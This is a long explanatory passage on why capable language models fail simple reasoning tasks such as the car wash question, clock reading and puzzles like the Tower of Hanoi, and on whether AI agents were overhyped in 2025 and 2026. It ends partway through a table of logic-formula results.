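# Reasoning failures in current AI models and the dispute over whether AI agents are overhyped

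## Reasoning models, agents and how the dispute began

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code runner and reading the results before the next step. Companies sell agents that write software, answer customers, search the web and shop. The models in these agents belong to the same family as those that have proved open conjectures in mathematics, yet they still get some easy questions wrong, and an agent may complete a long task on one attempt and fail on the next. Since early 2025, some people have argued that the industry has overhyped agents, and others that agents are at an early stage and improving fast. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because "agent" and "overhyped" each have more than one meaning.

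### How a language model writes

A language model continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, the software picks one of the likely ones, and the process repeats with that token added. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The pick is usually partly random, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

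The skill comes from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next word well across huge amounts of text. That text isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, so the model learns what fluent writing looks like. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows none, so the model may make up a date. Developers then refine the model in post-training. Two common methods, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, are rewarding answers that people prefer and, for subjects like maths and code, rewarding correct answers.

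A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before it answers. It computes each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so it can build on a partial result or drop a bad idea. The safety report gives a riddle as an example: something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then explained why that fitted. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

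OpenAI first released this kind of model to the public on 12 September 2024, with o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a large gain on the AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, averaged 12%. o1 averaged 74% with one answer per question, and 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 answers. Scores also rose as o1 spent more computing time on each question. That time costs money and doesn't always help. According to the safety report, reasoning models sometimes produce irrelevant or repetitive chains of reasoning.

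### From model to agent

A model by itself only outputs text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness (or "scaffold"), software that gives the model tools, memory, checks and retries.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a login page that accepts an empty password. The harness sends the model this request and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to open the login code. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the end of the text so far and sends everything back to the model. Next the model requests a run of the project's tests, and the harness reports that one fails. The model writes a change to the code and requests the tests again. If they pass, it outputs an ordinary message to the programmer instead of another tool request, and the loop stops. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes much the same sequence, with an extra round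 to fix a style error.

An agent does little more than take an action toward a goal and use the tool's result to choose the next action. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models that use tools in a loop and respond to feedback from their environment.

In Codex, the harness sends the whole history with every request, so the text keeps growing. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, and Bolin explains that an agent can use it up by making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. When the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, even if the bug is still there.

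Some products sold as agents don't work this way. Anthropic distinguishes agents, where the model chooses the next step, from workflows, where a programmer has fixed the steps in advance. Sellers use the word more loosely. According to The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* (2026), Microsoft spent months calling prompt templates agents. A survey of how many companies "use agents" may therefore count quite different products.

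### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The most quoted benchmark for coding agents has been SWE-bench Verified. It consists of 500 problems that users or developers reported in twelve open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent gets the problem report and the code, and its solution passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that scores rose from 40% to more than 80% within a year.

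Passing the tests is only part of what makes a change acceptable, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that an agent can do 80% of a programmer's tickets. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four experienced maintainers from three of the projects review AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. They reviewed 296, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. This doesn't prove a fixed limit, and METR doesn't claim that it does, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would have received comments and tried again. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

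Scoring rules can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that the tests in such benchmarks sometimes reject valid fixes because they were written to check for one particular fix. Anthropic reports that in a different benchmark, its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

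If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds on 75% of them will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), but at least once in three tries about 98% of the time. The higher figure is relevant to a programmer who can throw away two bad drafts, while the lower one is relevant to an airline, which needs every booking to go through.

Finally, a score depends on both the model and the harness. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and such an upgrade can change scores even if the model stays the same. Epoch AI now marks the benchmark as flawed.

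### Forecasts and verdicts, 2025 and 2026

In *Reflections*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), made the widely quoted forecast that in 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025), which dates the post to 6 January, changed "may" to "will" the next day. By the end of the year, City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* was reporting that Altman had predicted a complete upheaval of the workplace.

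Others in the industry made bolder claims. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from being very smart to doing things in the real world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotels. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) replied that same January that the year would bring only unreliable demos.

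Customers began complaining early. In March, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype* (Lazzaro, 2025) reported on a survey by the research firm CB Insights of more than 40 companies that had bought agents, nearly half of which named reliability as a problem. The sample was small, but the finding matched what users were experiencing with Manus, a Chinese "general agent" that had drawn great excitement that month and then performed erratically.

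Agents did better at coding. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April, and by 30 September the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, had called coding agents a "genuine step change" because they could run the code they had written and correct their own errors. Code suits the agent loop unusually well because the agent can use tests to check its progress at each round, whereas a hotel website provides no such clear feedback.

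Assessments of whether agents had lived up to their hype appeared around New Year. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport concluded that they had not. He granted that coding agents were impressive but found no equivalent for other work, and described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. City AM cited a McKinsey survey in which 62% of firms were experimenting with agents, but no more than 10% were scaling them up in any single business function. The Decoder argued that the year of the agent did happen, but quietly, because developers had trained ordinary chat models to plan and use tools without the user noticing. These views conflict less than they seem to, because Newport was looking for digital employees and The Decoder was looking for a change in how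 models work, which can happen without producing digital employees.

Coding agents improved sharply again while assessments of 2025 were still being published. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and acknowledged in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that by February they already looked too low. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the length of software task that its best model could complete half the time had risen from about five hours of human work to roughly twelve, with wide uncertainty. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions), which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the instructions unusually precise. In February, the *International AI Safety Report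 2026*, which covered evidence only up to December 2025, still listed independent multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. By late 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Consumer agents reached a mass audience in the autumn. *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* (Olson, 2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, gained 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, and that more than a quarter of them used it daily. Some users ended up checking whether it had read a bill properly or put the right items in the cart. Uber's finance chief said that agents arranged 500 food deliveries and four rides in the week of Halloween, out of 320 million trips and deliveries.

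### Three meanings of "overhyped"

People who call agents overhyped may be making any of three separate claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim, which Newport made about 2025, is that agents do less today than their makers promised. Anyone can check this by comparing a forecast with a product, though the result depends on whether they choose Altman's forecast, in which he said "may", or Benioff's, in which he spoke of "trillions". Those who reply that it is still "early" say agents are developing as forecast, but later than predicted, with coding arriving first and other work following.

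A much stronger claim is that the shortfall is built into the technology, so more time will not fix it. Marcus told Newport that agents built on large language models would never deliver what the industry had promised. Newport thinks Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, implicitly agreed when he said that this is really the "Decade of the Agent". That does not seem to follow, since someone who expects a decade of progress might think only that the predicted date was wrong. The "early" answer to the claim of a built-in limit is that the failures come from training, tools and checks that developers are still improving, so the failures should keep shrinking.

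The remaining claim is that the economic value of agents will come late or never, which could be true even if they do their tasks well. Olson accepts that agents can take over narrow kinds of drudgery but doubts that this will create enough demand to pay for the data centres. Olson estimates that paying for them would require agent use to grow by 2,000% to 3,000%. Investors have also begun to worry. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, the share who said companies were overinvesting in AI exceeded the share who disagreed by a record 38 percentage points. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, interprets this as a healthy correction rather than a sign that AI is worthless. Marcus, though sceptical of current models, expects the value to come late rather than never, with agents eventually worth trillions but probably not this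 decade. The "early" answer to this claim is that returns will lag behind what agents can do because companies must first reorganise their work around them.

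## Why capable models get simple questions wrong

People who believe that agents have a built-in limit often point to easy questions that strong models get wrong. Researchers call it jaggedness when a model does well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. These errors have quite different causes, and whether an error is evidence of a lasting limit depends on its cause.

### Fundamental failures, weak domains and fragile answers

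Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, collected the research on such errors and sorted them into three types.

A fundamental failure comes from a language model's design and training, so it affects many kinds of task. The best-known example is the "reversal curse". GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but when researchers asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it answered that it didn't have that information. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets plenty of practice producing the mother's name after the son's, but very little doing the reverse. BERT, an older model that learned by filling in blanks, doesn't have this problem.

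Other failures are limited to one domain, such as working out what someone else believes. In one standard test, researchers describe a closed container with the wrong label and ask what a person who hasn't opened it would expect to find inside. The correct answer is whatever the label says. Children learn this early, but GPT-4 struggled with tasks like it. Later reasoning models such as o1-mini pass many of the standard versions, though small changes to the story can still make them fail.

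The remaining type of failure is a lack of robustness, where a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong after a small change to the question. For example, one problem was to find Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. A model correctly answered 24, then failed when researchers added an irrelevant sentence about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago.

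These types overlap, and the survey often lists the same failure under two of them. The word "fundamental" also implies more permanence than the evidence supports. Many of the survey's examples come from studies published between 2022 and 2024, and an error common to every model in 2023 may disappear with a new training method.

### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) lists the assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

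The software company Opper then put the question to 53 models. According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, each model received no other instructions, had to choose "drive" or "walk", and had to fill in a field with its reasoning. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive". The other 42 mostly argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Opper then ran each model ten more times. Only five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right.

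Opper had a polling company give 10,000 people the same two buttons, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. The common reply that humans would fail too is partly correct, since more than a quarter of them did, but these people had no particular reason to stop and think. In a later study, trained raters chose the right action on similar questions 96.5% of the time, though the researchers had kept only the questions on which most raters agreed, which raises that figure.

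Another common defence is that the models that fail are typically small or have their "thinking" switched off, as IBM scientist Chris Hay said in the company's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. The evidence for the claim about thinking is fairly good. In May 2026, chorrocks tried a version of the question in consumer apps for *The Carwash Test, Part II*. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 all failed with thinking off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways.

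Model size explains much less. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, scored ten out of ten in Opper's test, whereas GPT-5.2 scored zero. Qwen3.6-Plus, from the Chinese company Alibaba, failed on all three of its settings in May, while a smaller Qwen model passed on both of its settings. Neither test is conclusive, because Opper left every model on its provider's default settings, so some may have done little reasoning, and chorrocks tried each setting only once, so any single pass or fail could be luck.

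More reasoning can also make answers worse. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, then treated the question as a riddle and switched to "walk". By May, DeepSeek had updated the model and the error was gone.

Some people blamed the question instead, because it never says where the car is. Jo's experiment tests this. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions, with the distance changed to 100 metres. Given only the question, the model got none right. When the instructions said that the user was at home and the car was in the driveway, it got 6 right. When they instead told it to write down the situation and the task before recommending anything, it got 17 right without any new facts. It had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those answers, and as getting the person there in the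 three wrong ones. Ambiguity was therefore not the main problem, at least for this model, since it still failed 14 times out of 20 after being told where the car was.

Jo's fix turned out to be fragile. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 when given the same instruction alone. When the instruction was placed inside two longer prompts, of the kind a real product uses, the model answered correctly 0 and 6 times out of 20.

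### How a short distance outweighs the missing car

The most likely explanation is that two cues favor different answers, and the stronger one determines what the model says. In ordinary text, the answer to whether to walk or drive a very short distance is nearly always to walk, so "50 meters" makes "walk" more probable. The need to bring the car makes "drive" more probable, but the model has to infer that need because it isn't in the question.

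Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured these pulls in seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the model itself, so that researchers can read the exact probability of each answer. For every question they computed a score

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that had grasped that the car must come along should favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

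That isn't what happened. In all seven models the two curves had nearly the same shape, with the car wash curve simply sitting lower:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ,

where d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant negative number. So the models did respond to the goal of washing a car, but only as a fixed push towards driving. In six of them the push was too weak at short range, and they switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at 50 or 100 metres because it had little preference for walking in the first place, even for coffee 10 metres away.

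This is good evidence for the tug-of-war, but only in a model's first inclination. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities before the models had written any reasoning, so the curves don't show what a model would conclude after thinking.

The models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. When Jo followed up Claude's wrong answers to the bare question by asking how the car would get washed if the user walked, Claude corrected itself 95% of the time, though that question is a large hint. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found something similar with 1,145 impossible tasks presented as planning or arithmetic, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Some models identified the problem but went ahead with the task anyway. When the researchers removed the task and asked about the underlying fact, those models could often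 state it. This failure therefore looks easier to fix than a lack of knowledge, because the developer has to get the model to use what it has already learned.

Familiar patterns also misled models on a very different test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 new, hand-made game environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists mistaking a new environment for another game as one of three common errors. A later model scored 99.9% on the same test, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, so this error was evidently not a permanent limit there.

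### Newer models and new questions

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said that the viral question no longer works on chatbots because "It's been learned." A correct answer to it therefore doesn't show that models have improved, since a developer may have fixed the published example while leaving the weakness in place. Checking whether the weakness remains requires new questions.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 such scenarios and dealt with a flaw in earlier tests. A model could get the car wash question right by always choosing the more cautious option, but it would then also drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. Each scenario therefore has two versions that differ by a tiny edit, such as changing the item to be moved from a couch to a lamp. The more cautious option is necessary in only one of them. A model's score is the percentage of the time it chooses that option when it is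 needed, minus the percentage when it is not. A model that ignores the difference scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

| | Chose the demanding option when needed | Chose it when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
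| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

When strong models get one of these questions wrong, they now usually assume a difficulty that isn't there, which is the opposite of the mistake that went viral. They still make the original mistake when some object has to be at the destination. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 was right in 47% of its attempts at questions of this type. So Danilevsky may be right about the published example, but the models had not applied whatever they learned from it to the tyre question.

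Most prompts that look like fixes also fail this test. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions, such as listing the conditions that the goal requires, on four models. Only one of the twelve pairings of instruction and model clearly improved results, and the improvement was small. Wu and colleagues report much better results from simple prompts, but every task in their benchmark is impossible, so a prompt that made a model more likely to call any task impossible would score well there.

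Li and colleagues tested models from July 2026 or earlier, but didn't include Claude Fable, GPT-6 or Gemini 4. For those, the closest evidence is SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* explains that the designers meant the questions to be hard for the models of the time and fairly easy for people. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human average of 83.7%, slightly above Claude Fable's 81.9%. By 8 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the human average, according to the leaderboard scores in Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

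The human figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so a gap of three points in either direction means little. The best models of late 2026 seem about level with ordinary people on trick questions chosen to expose models' weaknesses, though the models still get about one in seven wrong.

### Distractions, old information and hidden letters

The question about Jessica's age is one of a group of tests that take a problem a model can solve and change something that shouldn't matter. The most famous, GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), changed details such as the characters' names in school-maths problems, and models did worse on the altered versions. Other researchers replaced the number 2011 with 4680 throughout a 2011 competition problem. A model solved one version and failed the other, although both require the same method. Many people concluded that language models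 had memorised their mathematics.

This is now out of date as a verdict on what AI can do in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. Models have also proved conjectures that no one had proved before, so they cannot have memorised those proofs.

Models can still be distracted, at least in everyday questions. Wu and colleagues found that models fell for their impossible tasks more often when the text contained more irrelevant numbers, though those tasks may also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by writing 19 scenarios in three versions each, with a strong, medium or weak misleading cue. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue got weaker. Adding an irrelevant clause, such as the colour of a couch's fabric, made almost no difference. These models seem to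 be distracted by details that suggest a different answer, rather than by extra text as such.

Earlier information can also interfere with later updates. Suppose a long message thread sets a meeting for Monday, then moves it to Wednesday and finally to Friday. The model receives all three days in the text and has to pick the latest. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and Sun in which old information disrupted the retrieval of updates far more in language models than it does in people. Some researchers blame attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier word counts, and suggest that it is spread too thinly when a task is complex. There is stronger evidence for the error than for this explanation. One group of coding agents in the survey made what looks like much the same mistake when they replaced an unavailable software library and later went back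 to it.

Spelling and counting errors have another source. Tokens are numbers, so a word may reach the model without visible letters, and the model must have learned its spelling separately. When researchers asked a model which words in "People enjoy music" contain an "o", it listed all three, including "music".

Tokens can't be the only cause, however. Another model counted three a's in the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", which has four. The spaces probably gave each letter its own token, so tokenization didn't hide any letters. Song and colleagues also mention gaps in the training data and the way models represent each token's position as possible causes. They say models still can't count reliably on their own, though an agent that can run code can avoid the problem by writing a one-line program.

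### Reading a clock

Reading analog clocks is the clearest case of a simple visual task that models do poorly. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the best model on ClockBench, a clock-reading test, read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, against 89.1% for people. It also reported a median error of three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. By April 2026 the top score had risen to 50.6%, achieved by GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting, according to *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), which cites Stanford University's AI Index. The lowest-ranked model was Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered the car wash question correctly ten times out of ten.

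IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Technical University of Madrid, points out that a model reading a clock has to find the hands, judge where they point and turn that into a time. It could fail at any of these steps. An obvious explanation is that the model loses fine detail when it converts the picture into tokens, but that isn't the only possible one.

synthsentience (2026), in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, tested the steps separately on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One experiment used a single pointer on a half-circle of letters. When the tip of the pointer reached the letters, Opus read all 185 examples correctly. When the pointer was only three-quarters as long, its accuracy fell to 51%, and some answers were at nearly the opposite end of the scale. Sonnet fell from 94% to 47%. The models could apparently see the line, but they could not reliably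 judge where it would end up if it continued. The hour hand on a normal clock stops short of the numerals in just this way.

Longer hands alone didn't solve the problem, because the models then confused the hour hand with the minute hand. Colouring one red and the other blue, and telling the models which was which, almost eliminated those mix-ups. But the models still misinterpreted the hour hand's position. At 7:45 it is close to the 8, and both models gave the time as 8:45. They could explain the correct rule in words but didn't apply it to the picture, much like the models that failed to use their knowledge that a car must be at the car wash.

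Adding the rule to the prompt corrected several of these times, but both models then began to read 1:15 as 12:15. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 86% to 82% and Opus's rose from 76% to 80%, so there was no real gain overall. These results come from a personal blog and cover two models from the same company, so they may not hold for other models. They do show that some errors occur after the model has located the hands correctly, so a failure to see the clock can't explain all of them.

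### What a failure report needs to state

A single screenshot of a wrong answer proves that a model can fail, but a claim about models in general needs more evidence.

The report should name the exact model, the date, the reasoning setting and the product. In May, GPT-5.2 with thinking off failed the car wash question in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft Copilot, where chorrocks had added an instruction not to search the web or the user's files. A newer model can also do worse than the one it replaces. When the French company Mistral replaced the model behind its chatbot in April, the new one failed in all three modes, whereas the old one had passed in two.

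Reports of such tests should also give the number of attempts, because a model that usually fails can pass a single run. Perplexity's Sonar model was right on Opper's single run, using the strange argument that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. On ten further runs it made the same argument but wrongly chose "walk" every time.

The choice of questions matters even more. Wu and colleagues built their benchmark by rewriting tasks until a strong model failed them and keeping those versions. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of tasks, and eight models stayed below 30%. The researchers say the benchmark is not meant to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. Headlines that leave this out make the results look like an everyday error rate.

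Scoring errors can also make correct answers look like failures. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to versions of their questions with the hidden condition removed. When they gave it notes describing that condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes. People also need to answer the same questions in the same format, because more than a quarter of Opper's 10,000 respondents got wrong what any human was supposed to know.

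Results from even a careful test may not generalise. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first out of ten models on Li and colleagues' paired questions, slightly ahead of the human raters. But it came tenth out of twelve on Wu and colleagues' impossible tasks, where it avoided the trap only 14.4% of the time. Either result alone would be misleading about how well the model handles unstated conditions.

The claim that language models have a built-in limit matters most in the dispute about agents, and it requires the strongest evidence. To support it, an error would have to persist across several generations of models, on questions that developers haven't seen, with reasoning switched on and with the tools an agent would normally have. Clock reading looked like a good candidate for such an error in 2025, when the best score was 13.3%. It looks weaker now that the best score has almost quadrupled.

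## Whether reasoning breaks down on longer problems

The car wash question needs a single inference, but many tasks that companies want to give agents need hundreds of steps. Some researchers argue that reasoning models fail completely once a problem passes a certain size. The argument rests mainly on puzzle experiments at Apple and a short mathematical paper, both from the summer of 2025.

### Apple's four puzzles

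In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) chose to test models on puzzles because the models may already have seen the questions in published maths exams. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, but the models in the study scored lower, perhaps because their training data included the older exam. Puzzles also let the researchers make a problem bigger without changing its rules and check every move with a program.

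The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of n disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player has to move the other n − 1 disks onto the spare peg, and afterwards move them all again to put them back on top. If M(n) is the minimum number of moves, then

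M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Every extra disk roughly doubles the work: 255 moves for 8 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

The number of moves grows more slowly in the other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one gap, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rebuilds stacks of blocks in a new order, moving only the top block of a stack.

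The researchers tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and compared the Claude and DeepSeek models with versions that don't reason first. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and an attempt failed if it included a wrong move. The models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium ones, but every model's success rate fell to zero or close to it on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at 7 or 8 disks. DeepSeek R1 solved 18% of attempts with 8 disks and almost none with 9. In Checker Jumping and River Crossing, the drop came on puzzles that needed far fewer moves (24 moves with four checkers of each colour, and 11 moves with three pairs).

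The models' reasoning also got longer as the puzzles grew, but then got shorter as the models approached failure, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. When the researchers put a solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. That result is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, because the Hanoi method specifies every move. The Checker Jumping method was to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution itself.

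### Output limits, impossible crossings and a short program

On 10 June, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

One objection was that the full answer could exceed the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. Failures above 12 disks are therefore no evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped them from a revised version. But the collapse came at 8 or 9 disks, where the full list needs only about 2,500 to 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some of the shortened answers, but it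 can't explain wrong moves near the start. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 or 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10.

Lawsen also noticed that some of the river crossings had no solution. Six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving these cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases too, but replied that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

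Finally, Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote programs for 15 disks with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. The program is short because it only has to encode the rule behind the formula: move n − 1 disks aside, move the largest, then move the n − 1 back on top.

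Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models have probably seen this program in training, so writing it out reveals little about reasoning. They compare this to a student using software to solve an integral in a maths exam. Their objection about memory is fair, but an agent can normally run code, so for agents it matters more whether a model can write a working program for a problem it has never seen.

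### What later experiments left standing

Splitting the puzzle into stages should help if the length of the answer is the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a fixed number of moves at a time. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, so this part of Apple's finding held up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks on and often repeating the same legal moves in a loop.

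The River Crossing result held up less well. Given only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, in nearly 200 crossings. This task is long but simple, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody ever leaves their own agent and the same round trip works every time. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few plans work. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which the models Apple tested had failed to use to get three pairs across.

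A much weaker model can solve far larger Hanoi puzzles if it only ever has to make one move. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning, to solve 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves with no mistakes. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p, errors are independent and there is one rival answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

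1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

If one answer in a thousand is wrong, this vote produces a wrong move about once in a billion moves. People supplied the strategy and split the task into steps, so the experiment tested whether models could carry out a plan, but not whether they could devise one.

Voting also fails if the most common answer is wrong. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, applied the one-move method to Checker Jumping and found a few "hard steps" that a model got wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the wrong move. They then changed the method. Whenever the votes disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and the software took the vote over those plans. The success rates below are for GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting, without tools.

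| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One move at a time, with voting | With planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

With voting alone, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle at 15 and nearly always solved it at 16, so length alone can't have caused the failures. Different models also had largely different hard steps, which suggests that these steps aren't beyond language models in general.

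None of this settles whether models can write programs for unfamiliar problems. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested this ability with randomly generated logic formulas, which the models are very unlikely to have seen. A model receives the first terms of a formula and 32 examples of its inputs and outputs, and has to find the next term. Every known term can flip an output, so the model must first cancel the effect of all of them. With 127 known terms, about half of which are active in each example, this takes roughly 2,000 small checks.

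| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
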